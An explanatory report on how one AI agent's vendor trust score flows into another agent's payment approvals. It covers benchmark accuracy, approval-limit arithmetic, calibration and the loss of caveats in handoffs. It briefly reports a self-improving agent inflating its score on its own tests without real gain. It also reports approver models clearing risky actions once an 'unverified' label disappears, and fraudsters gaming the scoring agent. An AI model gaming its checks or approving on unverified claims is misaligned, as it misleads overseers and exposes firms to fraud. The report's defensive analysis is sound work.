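# Cascading trust in pipelines of AI agents: how one agent's risk or trust score propagates into payment and approval decisions

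## How does one agent's score come to move money?

A company's accounts payable department pays suppliers. Its clerks check that a bill is genuine and that the company ordered and received the goods before sending the money. Firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models with tools for taking steps towards a goal, such as reading a file or requesting a payment. A pipeline is a series of agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input.

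Some pipelines both vet vendors and pay them. A scoring agent investigates a new vendor and gives it a trust score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. A payment agent later uses that score to decide whether to pay an invoice without human review. The scoring agent is upstream of the payment agent (earlier in the pipeline), and the payment agent is downstream. In the handoff, the scoring agent passes its result and any accompanying context to the payment agent. Many commercial products instead use a risk score, where higher means riskier.

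### From vendor record to payment

Whether people or programs do the work, a purchase goes through much the same steps:

1. Vendor record: the firm enters a new vendor's legal name, address, tax number and bank account in its files. This is onboarding.
2. Purchase order: someone at the firm commits to buying a stated quantity at a stated price.
3. Receipt: someone confirms that the goods or services arrived.
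4. Invoice: the vendor asks for its money.
5. Three-way match: a clerk or a program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the receipt. Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts automatic matching among the essential features of an accounts payable agent.
6. Release: the firm instructs its bank or card provider to pay.

The three-way match tests a transaction well but does little to verify the vendor. If an impostor has got its own bank account into the vendor record, the order, receipt and invoice can all agree and the money still goes to the impostor. Companies have traditionally dealt with this by giving the steps to different people, so that nobody can both invent a vendor and pay it. The main concern in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, is the authority of finance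 agents, because an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes that separation. A pipeline with separate scoring and payment agents formally keeps the steps apart, but if the payment agent receives only the vendor's score, the whole chain still depends on a single assessment of the vendor.

### What goes into a vendor score

Six kinds of evidence are common. Identity checks establish whether a company with the vendor's name and tax number exists and who owns it. Bank checks show whether the account belongs to that company. Sanctions lists are government registers of people and companies it is illegal to pay. Financial data indicate whether the vendor is likely to stay in business. Security documents, such as independent audit reports, matter when the vendor will hold the firm's data. Payment history is often the most informative evidence, but new vendors have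 none.

Products differ in which of these they use. The Paypers, another trade outlet, describes a risk tool from the purchasing-software company Coupa that uses financial, judicial, news, community and third-party data. RapidRatings, which rates companies' financial health, supplies its ratings to Coupa's tools. So a vendor's score may include other firms' scores before any agent processes it.

United Nations University has published an unusually full account of how *Vanguard-MAS*, its set of agents for vetting technology suppliers, reaches a verdict. For suppliers that handle sensitive data, the system first rates the damage a product failure would do as low, medium or high. An investigator agent then searches the web for evidence of the vendor's capability in four areas, which cover matters such as encryption and the oversight of subcontractors. A table combines the damage rating and the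 capability grade into a risk level. For a vendor of medium capability, for example, the risk level matches the damage rating. The system next looks for security controls that would reduce the risk, and a "devil's advocate" agent searches for lawsuits and known software flaws. The system then gives one of three verdicts: engage, engage on conditions, or do not engage.

The verdict comes from a security inquiry, so a payment agent that took "engage" to mean "safe to pay" would be misreading it. None of the checks that UNU lists concerns the vendor's bank account, because UNU built the system for a purpose other than approving payments and keeps human review in the process. One check confirms that each cited web address loads, which proves that the page exists but not that its contents are true (a separate mode of the system adds an agent for fact-checking).

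### One invoice, start to finish

An invented firm makes the mechanism easier to follow. Its settings are these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| New vendors a year | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent vendors among them | 20 |
| Cut-off: the score a vendor must reach for payment without human review | 80 |
| Approval limit: the largest payment that may go out without human review | $18,500 |
| Cost of one human review | $40 |

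The payment agent pays an invoice by itself only if the vendor's score is at least 80 and the amount is no more than $18,500. All other invoices go to a person.

In March a warehouse manager at the firm wants to hire a company the firm has never used to do safety inspections of the storage racks at six sites. The company fills in the onboarding form with its registration number, tax form and bank account. The scoring agent looks up the registration, finds no match on the sanctions lists, reads two years of accounts and returns a score of 86. It adds a few lines of explanation, including that it could not confirm who holds the bank account. The score goes into the vendor record.

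The manager raises a purchase order for $18,000. In April six inspection reports arrive by email, and the manager marks the service as received. The invoice follows a week later. The payment agent reads it, finds that it matches the order and receipt, and looks up the vendor's score. The score is 86, above the required 80, and the amount is under the $18,500 limit, so the agent instructs the bank to pay, and the money leaves that night.

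If the scoring agent had returned 79, or the vendor had charged $18,600, the invoice would have gone to a clerk for a $40 review. The clerk might have called one of the six sites to ask whether anyone had seen an inspector. If the company is one of the 20 fraudulent vendors and the reports are fakes, skipping the review costs $18,000, enough to pay for 450 reviews. Whether 80 and $18,500 are sensible settings depends on how often vendors above the cut-off turn out to be fraudulent, which can't be determined from the two comparisons.

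### Four ways a score acts downstream

The invented firm applies a fixed cut-off to the score, and business software offers this as a standard option. Workday's *Route Expense Reports Based on Risk*, part of its administrator guide, explains how customers can let low-risk expense reports skip approval and send high-risk ones for additional approval. SAP's *Engagement Request Process* describes a similar arrangement for suppliers, in which answers to a screening questionnaire produce a numerical risk score and customers can make approval steps depend on it. A Coupa patent application by Sadeddin and Harris covers a system in which an account's rating determines whether a transaction needs one more approval. The closest match to the invented firm is Ramp, which advises its customers to route invoices by factors such as amount and vendor risk score and to require approval only when necessary.

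A fixed rule is predictable and easy to audit, but it uses only the score. An 86 with a worrying note about the bank account therefore passes just like an 86 with no concerns.

A score can instead arrive as text that a model weighs along with everything else. Ramp's bill-payment software works with such text. Ramp says an AI review compares each bill with the customer's written policy, using contracts, purchase orders, budgets and supporting documents, and flags inconsistencies. According to ITDigest, the people who approve bills get a recommendation and a summary of the vendor's history. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes a model that reads a firm's plain-English policy on staff expenses and recommends approval, review or rejection. Customers can let its approval recommendations take effect automatically, for instance on expenses under $1,000. Automatic approval may already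 be on for new customers who keep the default workflows.

If the invented firm had worked this way, the payment agent might have held the invoice because of the note about the bank account, or it might have paid. A model that weighs text may not reach the same outcome from the same score of 86 twice, and the text may have changed before reaching it. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) simulated company systems with up to 200 agents at the software firm SAP. In one of their two designs, a small model writes the instructions for each downstream agent from the task and the earlier results, which can include summaries and partial findings. A payment agent in that design would read another model's account of the score.

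A score that sets a spending limit can affect many invoices. The invented firm might raise the approval limit to $40,000 for every vendor that scores 95 or more. If a vendor got a 95 by mistake, the firm could then approve any number of its invoices, each up to $40,000, until someone noticed. Ramp's expense agent has similar settings that let customers allow automatic approval below a chosen amount, and for merchants or categories they regard as low risk. But an administrator chooses the amounts by hand, and no score changes them.

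The score may also sit in the vendor record until another process reads it. Workday's *Automate Supplier Workflows*, updated in September 2026, describes an example. A customer can set up as many as 20 workflows, each with up to five rules and five actions. The rules can respond to a supplier's risk level or score, and the actions include overwriting the supplier's risk, status and segment. One workflow can therefore write a value that another reads later. Workday also runs a daily job that tests date conditions, such as those tied to an insurance certificate, so a customer can schedule fresh checks, though someone has to set them up first.

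Storing values reduces the risk of copying errors. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a set of payment agents from Mastercard and Singapore Management University that keeps card details and some intermediate results in stored variables. Later agents retrieve these values, so no model has to retype a card number. On 1,000 simulated requests of four types, GPT-4.1, the best model tested, succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on every type. But storage also preserves values that are wrong or out of date. When the inspection company sends the invented firm a second invoice in October, the payment agent will retrieve the score of 86 from March, even if the company has changed since.

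### What firms let agents do today

Deployed systems mostly stop short of moving money automatically. UNU's agents end with a recommendation, and automatic re-assessment and a connection to purchasing software are still planned. Ramp's software can turn an invoice into a bill automatically if the policy checks pass and the vendor has enough of a track record. An elevated fraud risk blocks this until someone dismisses the warning, and the new bill still goes through the customer's approval workflow. The track record includes how accurately the software has assigned accounting codes to the vendor's past bills. This is an odd measure of trust, but the automation here saves only data entry. Ramp does fully automate payment of eligible invoices by creating a virtual card for the exact amount and entering it in the vendor's payment portal on the due date.

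PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports production figures that Coupa announced in August 2026 for an agent that assembles batches of payments. In its first five weeks, the agent assembled 14 batches with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The average payment was about $8,400, well below the invented firm's approval limit. A person or a separate system must approve the release, so a release could happen without any person seeing it. The separate system could be a payment gate, which is ordinary software that checks fixed rules before money moves and that no agent can overrule.

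Estimates of how common this is vary widely between surveys. In Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 5* (2026), 34% of 194 accounts payable and finance leaders were piloting AI and 23% were deploying it across several functions. The Institute of Financial Operations & Leadership, a professional body, found that only 19% of organisations currently use AI in accounts payable, with a further 30% planning to start within a year (IFOL, 2026). O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, covers a study by the research firm Forrester in which 67% already use AI for particular accounts payable tasks. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* covers a survey of 100 finance chiefs at mid-sized companies, 79% of whom said agents handle at least a quarter of their accounting and finance work.

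Averaging these numbers would be misleading because "using AI" covers everything from reading a scanned invoice to approving one. Each survey also had a finance software vendor as a sponsor or participant. The figure closest to the pipelines described above is from the Hackett Group, a consultancy, which reports that 21% of companies run agents in production in payables. SAP's *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs* quotes it without a date, but the surrounding text suggests 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

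IFOL's breakdown by task is more useful than its headline figure. Among organisations that use AI in accounts payable, 58% use it to capture invoice data, 49% for matching and approvals, and 40% to detect duplicates or fraud. This means that roughly 9% of all organisations use AI in matching and approvals, and 8% use it to detect duplicates or fraud. Neither figure measures how many firms let an agent release money.

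There is less evidence on whether firms let agents release payments, and it suggests that firms are more cautious about this step. PYMNTS (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, 43% of the finance chiefs whose firms were using or piloting agents would let them carry out tasks with human approval, and none would allow full autonomy. In PYMNTS's *CFOs Are Letting AI Into the Finance Function, Carefully* (2025), from December, 52% would let AI recommend changes to payment timing and liquidity while people kept the final say. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and purchasing leaders in 2026 and found that a clear majority keep a human in control. The most common organisational obstacle, named by 71%, was lack of trust in autonomous decisions.

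The exceptions are low-value purchases. Christoph Menne, a partner at the German consultancy apsolut, told SAP that some European customers are starting to let agents handle the buying of low-value goods and services entirely. None of these surveys shows how many firms release payments based on a vendor's score with no person involved. If the practice is spreading, it is most likely to be used for small invoices from vendors with good scores, and a fraudulent vendor who knows this can keep its invoices small.

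## How accurate are vendor scores, and where should the approval limit sit?

Whether the invented firm's cut-off of 80 and approval limit of $18,500 are sensible depends on two error rates. The missed-fraud rate is the share of fraudulent vendors that reach the cut-off. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest vendors that fall below it and take up a reviewer's time needlessly.

None of the tests described below measured these rates for an agent that scores new vendors. They covered related tasks, such as spotting bad payments, checking invoices and choosing suppliers in a simulated market.

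### What the nearest tests measured

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detectors on simulated purchases by AI agents. Both work at Gordon AI, and the main detectors were their own open-source software. They based the simulation's prices and failure rates on real records, including 1,068 payments. They then added 20 kinds of fraud, with 23 to 46 cases of each. They set the detectors' thresholds using only purchases without fraud, so that at most 10% of those would go to review.

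The detectors wrongly flagged 6.5% of fresh clean traffic, and they flagged eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no more often than that. They caught 96% of replayed payment requests and every case in which an agent's claimed identity differed from its authenticated one, which only requires comparing two values. But they caught only 6% of payments redirected to a substitute payee and 3% of overcharges by genuine sellers. Overcharging is hard to catch because prices also change in honest sales, and 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price. With so few cases of each kind of fraud, the detection rates could be off by about 19 points either way.

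The share of fraud the detectors caught also depended on how much review the operator would accept. They caught 26% of all fraud with a review budget of 1%, 44% with a budget of 5% or 10%, and 69% with a budget of 20%. Srivastava and Paul separately used an unnamed language model to check the purchasing agents' stated reasoning for four kinds of fraud. It caught 26% of the cases on average, with 13.3% false alarms, while hand-written patterns caught 20% with no false alarms in the test.

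No detector in the benchmark scored a vendor's history or reputation, which Srivastava and Paul consider the largest unused signal. Their results therefore apply to checks on a payment, not to vendor scores, which are supposed to add that missing signal.

The supplier-invoice task in *AppSci-Bench*, by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) at the software company Uniphore, is closer to accounts payable work. A language model interviews a simulated business user to learn when the company wants an invoice stopped, then writes and deploys an agent that checks 60 new invoices against contracts and company policy. Correct decisions to flag or pass an invoice make up 30% of the agent's score, the share of faulty invoices it catches makes up another 30%, and naming and explaining the fault make up the rest. The published results combine all four parts, so they don't show the separate rates of missed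 faults and false alarms.

Two people who built checkers with an AI coding assistant available each scored 0.99 out of 1. Three agents built by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72, with a spread of 0.38. On a stricter measure, which takes the worst of three separately built agents on each invoice, Claude Opus 5 scored between 26% and 97%, depending on the software around the model and on whether its instructions included a round of self-improvement. Two of the three agents behind the 26% had broken the required answer format, so much of that range reflects whether the model built working software more than how well it judged invoices.

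A firm also shouldn't rely on the builder's own tests. In the one self-improvement step that Srivastava and colleagues analysed for this task, the agent's score on tests the model had written rose by 54.9 points, but its score on the new invoices didn't change. The faults in this task were also mismatches between an invoice and what the parties had agreed, whereas the inspection company's invoice in the worked example matched its order and receipt.

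The closest thing to a test of vendor judgement is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. The models bought stock from a list of 576 suppliers, 152 of which cheated by inflating prices, charging fake fees, delivering less than was ordered or shipping defective goods. The share of spending that went to cheating suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but still spent 18.48% with cheating suppliers. The results varied widely between runs, though, and for 15 of the 18 models the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the average.

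All the models contacted cheats about as often as expected from the cheats' share of the supplier list. They differed in how often those contacts led to an order, from 4.0% to 31.7%. A model can drop a supplier over price without suspecting fraud, so these percentages are not rates of missed fraud. The models also never had to write down a score for another agent to use. Some of the cheats behaved exactly like honest suppliers until the goods arrived, so vetting them beforehand could not have exposed them.

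Evidence from real payments is scarcer. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compares language models with CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning classifier, on 16,140 transactions from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. It reports only differences from CatBoost, so the actual error rates are unknown. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw one transaction at a time, the share of frauds it caught was 21.6 percentage points below CatBoost's. With the customer's recent history added, that share was 5.0 points above CatBoost's, but the share of stolen money it stopped was 7.6 points below CatBoost's because it missed more of the large frauds. A new vendor has no payment history, so the result without history is probably the better guide to onboarding.

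The invented firm's scoring agent read two years of the inspection company's accounts, but in *AuditFraudBench* (2026) even strong models had limited ability to detect fraudulent misstatements in audited company reports. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models which categories of merchant are risky, giving them only the category names. Four of the models agreed fairly well with four years of payment data (correlations of 0.56 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that models have sensible general ideas about risk, but knowing that telemarketing is riskier than groceries doesn't help much in identifying which telemarketers are fraudulent.

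### Why 80 does not mean an 80% chance of honesty

Calibration is the match between a stated probability and how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 20 of them. A trust score of 80 is usually just points on a scale, though it looks like a probability. The only way to find out what the score means is to count how many vendors who received it turned out to be fraudulent.

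Scores can rank vendors well and still be badly calibrated. If the scoring agent halved all its scores, the ranking would stay the same, but no vendor would reach 80. The correlations Wang and colleagues found are evidence only about ranking.

A model's stated confidence can also be inaccurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering. OpenAI's model stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs correction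 before it is read as a probability.

These tests used questions with known answers, and there is even less evidence on fraud detection. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and none reported evidence on calibration.

What a score means also depends on the base rate, which is how common fraud is among all the vendors that apply. At the invented firm it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Suppose 95% of honest vendors and 10% of fraudulent ones reach the cut-off:

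| | Honest | Fraudulent | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new vendors | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Score 80 or more | 931 | 2 | 0.21% |
| Score below 80 | 49 | 18 | 27% |

Of the vendors that score above the cut-off, 99.8% are honest. Nearly three in four of those below it are honest too, because the firm has far more honest vendors than dishonest ones.

Suppose the same scoring agent, with the same error rates, works for a firm where 10% of new vendors are fraudulent. Of 1,000 vendors, 855 honest and 10 fraudulent ones would pass. Fraudulent vendors would make up 1.16% of those that pass, more than five times the share in the previous example. A company that sells a scoring agent therefore can't tell a customer what a score of 86 means without knowing how common fraud is among the vendors that apply to that customer.

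### Deriving the approval limit

The share of fraud among the vendors that pass is the number the approval limit needs. Call it p, the invoice amount A and the cost of a review c. If the firm pays automatically, it loses A with probability p, so on average it loses p × A. If it reviews the invoice first, it spends c whether or not the vendor is honest. Automatic payment is therefore cheaper as long as

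p × A < c, which is the same as A < c ÷ p.

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues derived this rule for bank transfers in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020). In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. Letting the transfer through costs €100 on average, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate. They add that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, so a score that only ranks transfers is not enough.

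For the invented firm, p is 2 ÷ 933, or about 0.21%, and c is $40. The limit is about $18,660, which the firm has rounded down to $18,500. At that amount, the cost of review and the loss to fraud are nearly equal. If each of the 933 vendors sends one invoice for $18,500, reviewing all of them costs $37,320, and paying all of them without review loses $37,000 to the two fraudulent vendors.

Suppose fraudsters then work out what the scoring agent looks for, and 60% of them pass. Of the 943 vendors that now reach the cut-off, 12 are fraudulent. This raises p to about 1.27%, so the limit should fall to about $3,140. If the firm leaves the limit at $18,500 and each fraudulent vendor sends one invoice for that amount, it loses $222,000, whereas reviewing every invoice would have cost $37,720.

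| Fraudulent vendors that pass | Number passing | p | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.11% | $37,280 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.21% | $18,660 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.64% | about $6,250 |
| 60% | 12 | 1.27% | about $3,140 |

The firm would see little difference on its screens. Ten more vendors a year would score 80 or above, an increase of about 1%, and their scores would look like other vendors' scores.

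The 10% missed-fraud rate in the worked example is also optimistic compared with the benchmark evidence. The detectors in *Agentic Commerce Bench* caught 44% of fraud with a false-alarm rate close to the invented firm's 5%. If the scoring agent did no better, 56% of fraudulent vendors would pass and the limit would be about $3,370. The comparison is loose, since Srivastava and Paul tested detectors on payments, and a scoring agent has more time and different evidence. Still, a firm that has never measured its own missed-fraud rate has little reason to assume 10%.

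Under the same rule, a $40 review is never worth it for an invoice under $40, even if the vendor is certainly a fraud. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's records was $0.007, so at an assumed $1 per review, checking a typical payment costs 143 times the payment amount. In their cost model, running the detectors and reviews pays for itself only once the median payment reaches about $0.05.

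### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the firm loses the whole payment and that a review catches every fraud. If the firm could usually recover half the money, the limit would double to $37,320.

The limit would also double if reviewers caught only half the frauds, because each review would prevent only half the loss and so be worth its $40 only on larger invoices. The higher limit would be the best the firm could do with poor reviewers, but the firm would still be worse off overall. The same applies if the reviewer is another AI agent that tends to make the scoring agent's mistakes.

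A review can cost more than the reviewer's time. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe the system Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They reject a plain comparison of price times fraud probability with a fixed threshold, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers. Their formula includes the profit on an honest order and the cost of annoying an honest customer. A firm paying invoices can leave out the profit. If f is the cost of delaying an honest vendor, such as a lost early-payment discount, the formula becomes

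A < (c + f) ÷ p − f.

With f at $20, the invented firm's limit rises from $18,660 to $27,970.

Repeat invoices lower the limit. The worked example gives each vendor one invoice, but a fraudulent vendor that gets paid will send another. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 943 of the 1,141 deals with cheating suppliers involved an item that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice. If a fraudulent vendor could collect on five equal invoices before anyone noticed, and a review of the first would have exposed it, the $18,660 has to cover all five, or $3,732 each.

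The rule also treats all vendors above the cut-off alike, although a vendor scoring 81 is presumably riskier than one scoring 97. Suppose both fraudulent vendors that pass are among 133 vendors scoring from 80 to 84. For that group, p is 1.5% and the limit should be $2,660. Invoices for $18,400 may well also have a higher p than invoices for $900, since Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to gather just below whatever boundary a company sets.

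### How a correct limit goes wrong

A firm measures p for particular vendors, over a set period, with one version of the scoring agent. Drift is a change in any of these that makes the old measurement misleading. In the Coinbase data, eight of the nine weeks had between 38 and 103 frauds each. The other week had 235, of which 206 belonged to one coordinated attack using small payments. Tan and colleagues tried retraining CatBoost periodically, but this caught only 9.2 percentage points more of the attack than the version they didn't retrain, because the latest training data came from before the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared each payment with the customer's recent ones, caught 38.4 points more. Looking at current behaviour can therefore help when statistics about past fraud are out of date.

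The firm can cause drift itself by upgrading the model behind its scoring agent. Newer models in *ConfidenceBench* were not always better calibrated than older ones. If a new model gave most vendors five more points, a cut-off of 80 would admit vendors that used to score 75.

Stale data causes a similar problem for a single vendor, such as the inspection company, whose March score the firm still uses in October. Experience with the vendor helps only if someone feeds it back into the score. In *E-Commerce Bench*, cheating suppliers made up a larger share of completed deals late in the year than early in the year for 17 of the 18 models, although the models had more experience by then. Fan and colleagues do not establish why. One difficulty for the models was that the simulation never identified the supplier of a defective batch.

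Reusing a score for another purpose can do more damage than either. Suppose the invented firm buys a rating of vendors' financial health, sets the cut-off so that 95% of vendors pass, and lets the payment agent rely on it. The rating may predict bankruptcy very well, but if it is unrelated to fraud, 95% of fraudulent vendors pass too. Then p is 2%, the same as if the firm had no score, and the limit should be $2,000.

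### Recalibrating when fraud is rare

The firm can correct all of these problems by measuring p again. It needs the score each vendor had on the day it was paid, and enough time for any fraud to be discovered. It can then count the frauds in each band of scores, although there are so few that p is hard to measure.

Suppose the firm finds two fraudulent vendors among the 933 that passed last year. A count that small is consistent with a true p anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.77% (a 95% confidence interval). The corresponding approval limits range from over $150,000 down to about $5,200.

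A year without fraud among 933 vendors doesn't justify an approval limit of $18,500. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 933 vendors that is 0.32%, which would put the limit at $12,440. A limit of $18,500 would require about 1,390 vendors without a fraud, or roughly 18 months' worth. The $40,000 limit that the firm considered for vendors scoring 95 or more would require 3,000 such vendors without a fraud, more than the firm takes on in three years.

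More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulated medical risks, with a true rate of 3% in one set of tests. With 3,000 cases to learn from, a model called TabICLv2 predicted an average risk more than 0.6 percentage points too low. Underestimating p by the same proportion would set the approval limit more than a quarter too high. Two other models did as well as an established statistical method once they had 1,000 cases.

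Confirming cases also takes time. Tan and colleagues wait before training their system on a week's payments, because customers need time to dispute charges. The invented firm may wait much longer, because it is the victim itself and no customer will complain about a rack inspection that never happened. If the firm rejects a vendor, it may never learn whether that vendor was dishonest. Tan and colleagues also can't observe what would have happened with payments their system blocks, so they estimate those outcomes from slightly less suspicious payments that went through.

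The firm could get information sooner by reviewing some vendors that the rules would have paid automatically. If it picked 200 of them at random each year, the reviews would cost $8,000. Assuming a review always exposes fraud, the firm would have a 38% chance of finding at least one fraudulent vendor in a normal year. If 60% of fraudsters were getting through, the chance would be 94%. A sample this small can't measure p precisely, but two or three frauds in it would be a good reason to lower the limit at once.

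The firm must also decide how much to trust old cases. Amazon's system can give more weight to recent orders and to those near the boundary between passing and investigation, which helps it keep up with fraudsters. Amazon has a huge number of orders to learn from, but a firm with two confirmed frauds a year will have almost nothing left to count if it discounts its older cases. It can instead base its limit on the cautious end of the range, much as Tan and colleagues adopt a new blocking rule only if it still looks good after allowing for chance. For the invented firm, with two known frauds among 933 vendors, that means a limit of about $5,200.

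## What is lost when a score passes from one agent to the next?

Suppose two vendors at the invented firm both score 82. The scoring agent checked the first against the company register and bank records. For the second, it had only a questionnaire the vendor filled in about itself, and it switched between 82 and 55 before returning the higher number. The payment agent receives 82 for both, which is above the cut-off, so it will pay either vendor up to $18,500 without review.

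The handoff drops both the scoring agent's uncertainty and the verification status, which records whether anyone checked a claim, who did so and against what. Neither can be inferred from the other, because an agent can be sure of a score that rests only on the vendor's word, or unsure about a vendor whose documents have all been checked.

Losing them costs money if they help to predict fraud. Suppose again that both fraudulent vendors that pass are among the 133 scoring from 80 to 84. Treating all 133 alike gives an approval limit of $2,660. If 33 of them had only filled in a questionnaire, and both fraudulent vendors were among those 33, that group's fraud rate would be 6.1% and its limit would be $660. A firm that keeps only the score can't set that lower limit, because it can't identify those 33 vendors.

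### Why the payment agent can't recover the doubt

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's doubt is lost in the handoff. An agent may find several options plausible before it commits to an output, but it passes on only the one it chose. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case and 36%, 34% and 30% in another, and sends the first query both times. The handoff is many-to-one, meaning that many different states of belief lead to the same output.

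A payment agent that estimates risk from the score alone must give both vendors the same estimate, however capable it is, because its input is 82 in both cases. It can look for new evidence, for example in the invoice, but that produces a new estimate and doesn't recover the information the scoring agent had.

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain result arrives in a tidy form, such as a completed field or a valid instruction, and the next agent treats it as more reliable than it is. This can happen even if no agent lies or breaks a rule.

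### How much doubt a number, a sentence or a hidden state can carry

To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, questions from HotpotQA, a test that often requires combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. It did this 20 times per question, and the researchers grouped the answers that meant the same thing. They measured how widely the answers were spread with semantic entropy:

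H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the 20 answers in group i. H is zero if all the answers agree, and it grows as they spread across more groups. Questions with a high H counted as uncertain.

A second program then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the first model handed over. The researchers compared four handoffs:

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
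| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen uncertain case ranks above a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The program correctly ranked about two in three pairs of uncertain and stable cases using the numerical score, and about seven in eight using hidden states.

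Accuracy is harder to interpret here. Shi and colleagues classed 79% of the 600 questions in a related analysis as uncertain. If the handoff comparison had the same mix, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been right as often as the one that read the description in words.

Using hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.256 over using the answer alone. The numerical score gave about a fifth of that gain, and the description gave about two thirds. So if the hypothetical firm can add only one thing to its score of 82, a sentence on why the agent was uncertain is probably more useful than a second number.

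The experiment provides less evidence about how often scores are wrong. It tested whether a later program could tell that the model's answers had varied between attempts, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A scoring agent that reads a convincing forgery may return 82 all 20 times. Qwen-1.5B was also very erratic, giving about eight different answers per 20 attempts. The strict threshold behind the 79% figure counted answers as uncertain only if their entropy, divided by log 20, was at least 0.5. An even split between two answers gives log 2 ÷ log 20, or 0.23, so an agent that returned 82 half the time and 55 the other half would not have counted as uncertain.

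### Are hidden states worth passing on?

Shi and colleagues favour hidden states because a single number merges different causes of doubt that call for different responses. For instance, an agent with weak evidence should search again, while one with an unclear request should ask the user a question. Words can name the cause, but their effect depends on the phrasing. The researchers suggest feeding the hidden states to the next model as a few extra input vectors, or handing over part of the first model's internal state directly. A small program could also turn the hidden states into a risk score, though this would reduce them to one number again.

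All of this requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The two models must also be compatible, so replacing the scoring agent's model could break the link. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and also that hidden states are harder to interpret than words or scores. They recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the handoff. Auditors and clerks at the invented firm would need one for every disputed payment.

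A simpler option is for the firm to run the scoring agent several times and record the range of scores. Hidden states were useful in the experiment because they helped predict how much 20 answers would vary, and repeated runs measure that variation directly. This takes more computing but no access to the model's internals, and it is probably worthwhile for a score that can release $18,500 at a time.

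### How "unverified" turns into "authorised"

A sentence explaining the doubt helps only if it reaches the payment agent intact. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied how such caveats get lost by accident. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, each acceptable only with verified authorisation. One was to approve a $9,800 vendor invoice that had no matching purchase order. An approver, which was a language model, read the action with a note and then approved or refused it. The action stayed the same while the note took four forms. The table gives the approval rates for four of the 11 models tested:

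| What the note said about authorisation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 77.0% |
| An agent asserts it, marked "unverified" | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| "This action is authorized" | 60.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| The same claim, marked "verified" | 60.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

When the note no longer marked the claim as unverified or named the agent making it, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for risky actions rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 9% to 98%. Both models treated the unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. Other models ignored the marker even when it was present. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim and 99% when it contained a claim marked as unverified.

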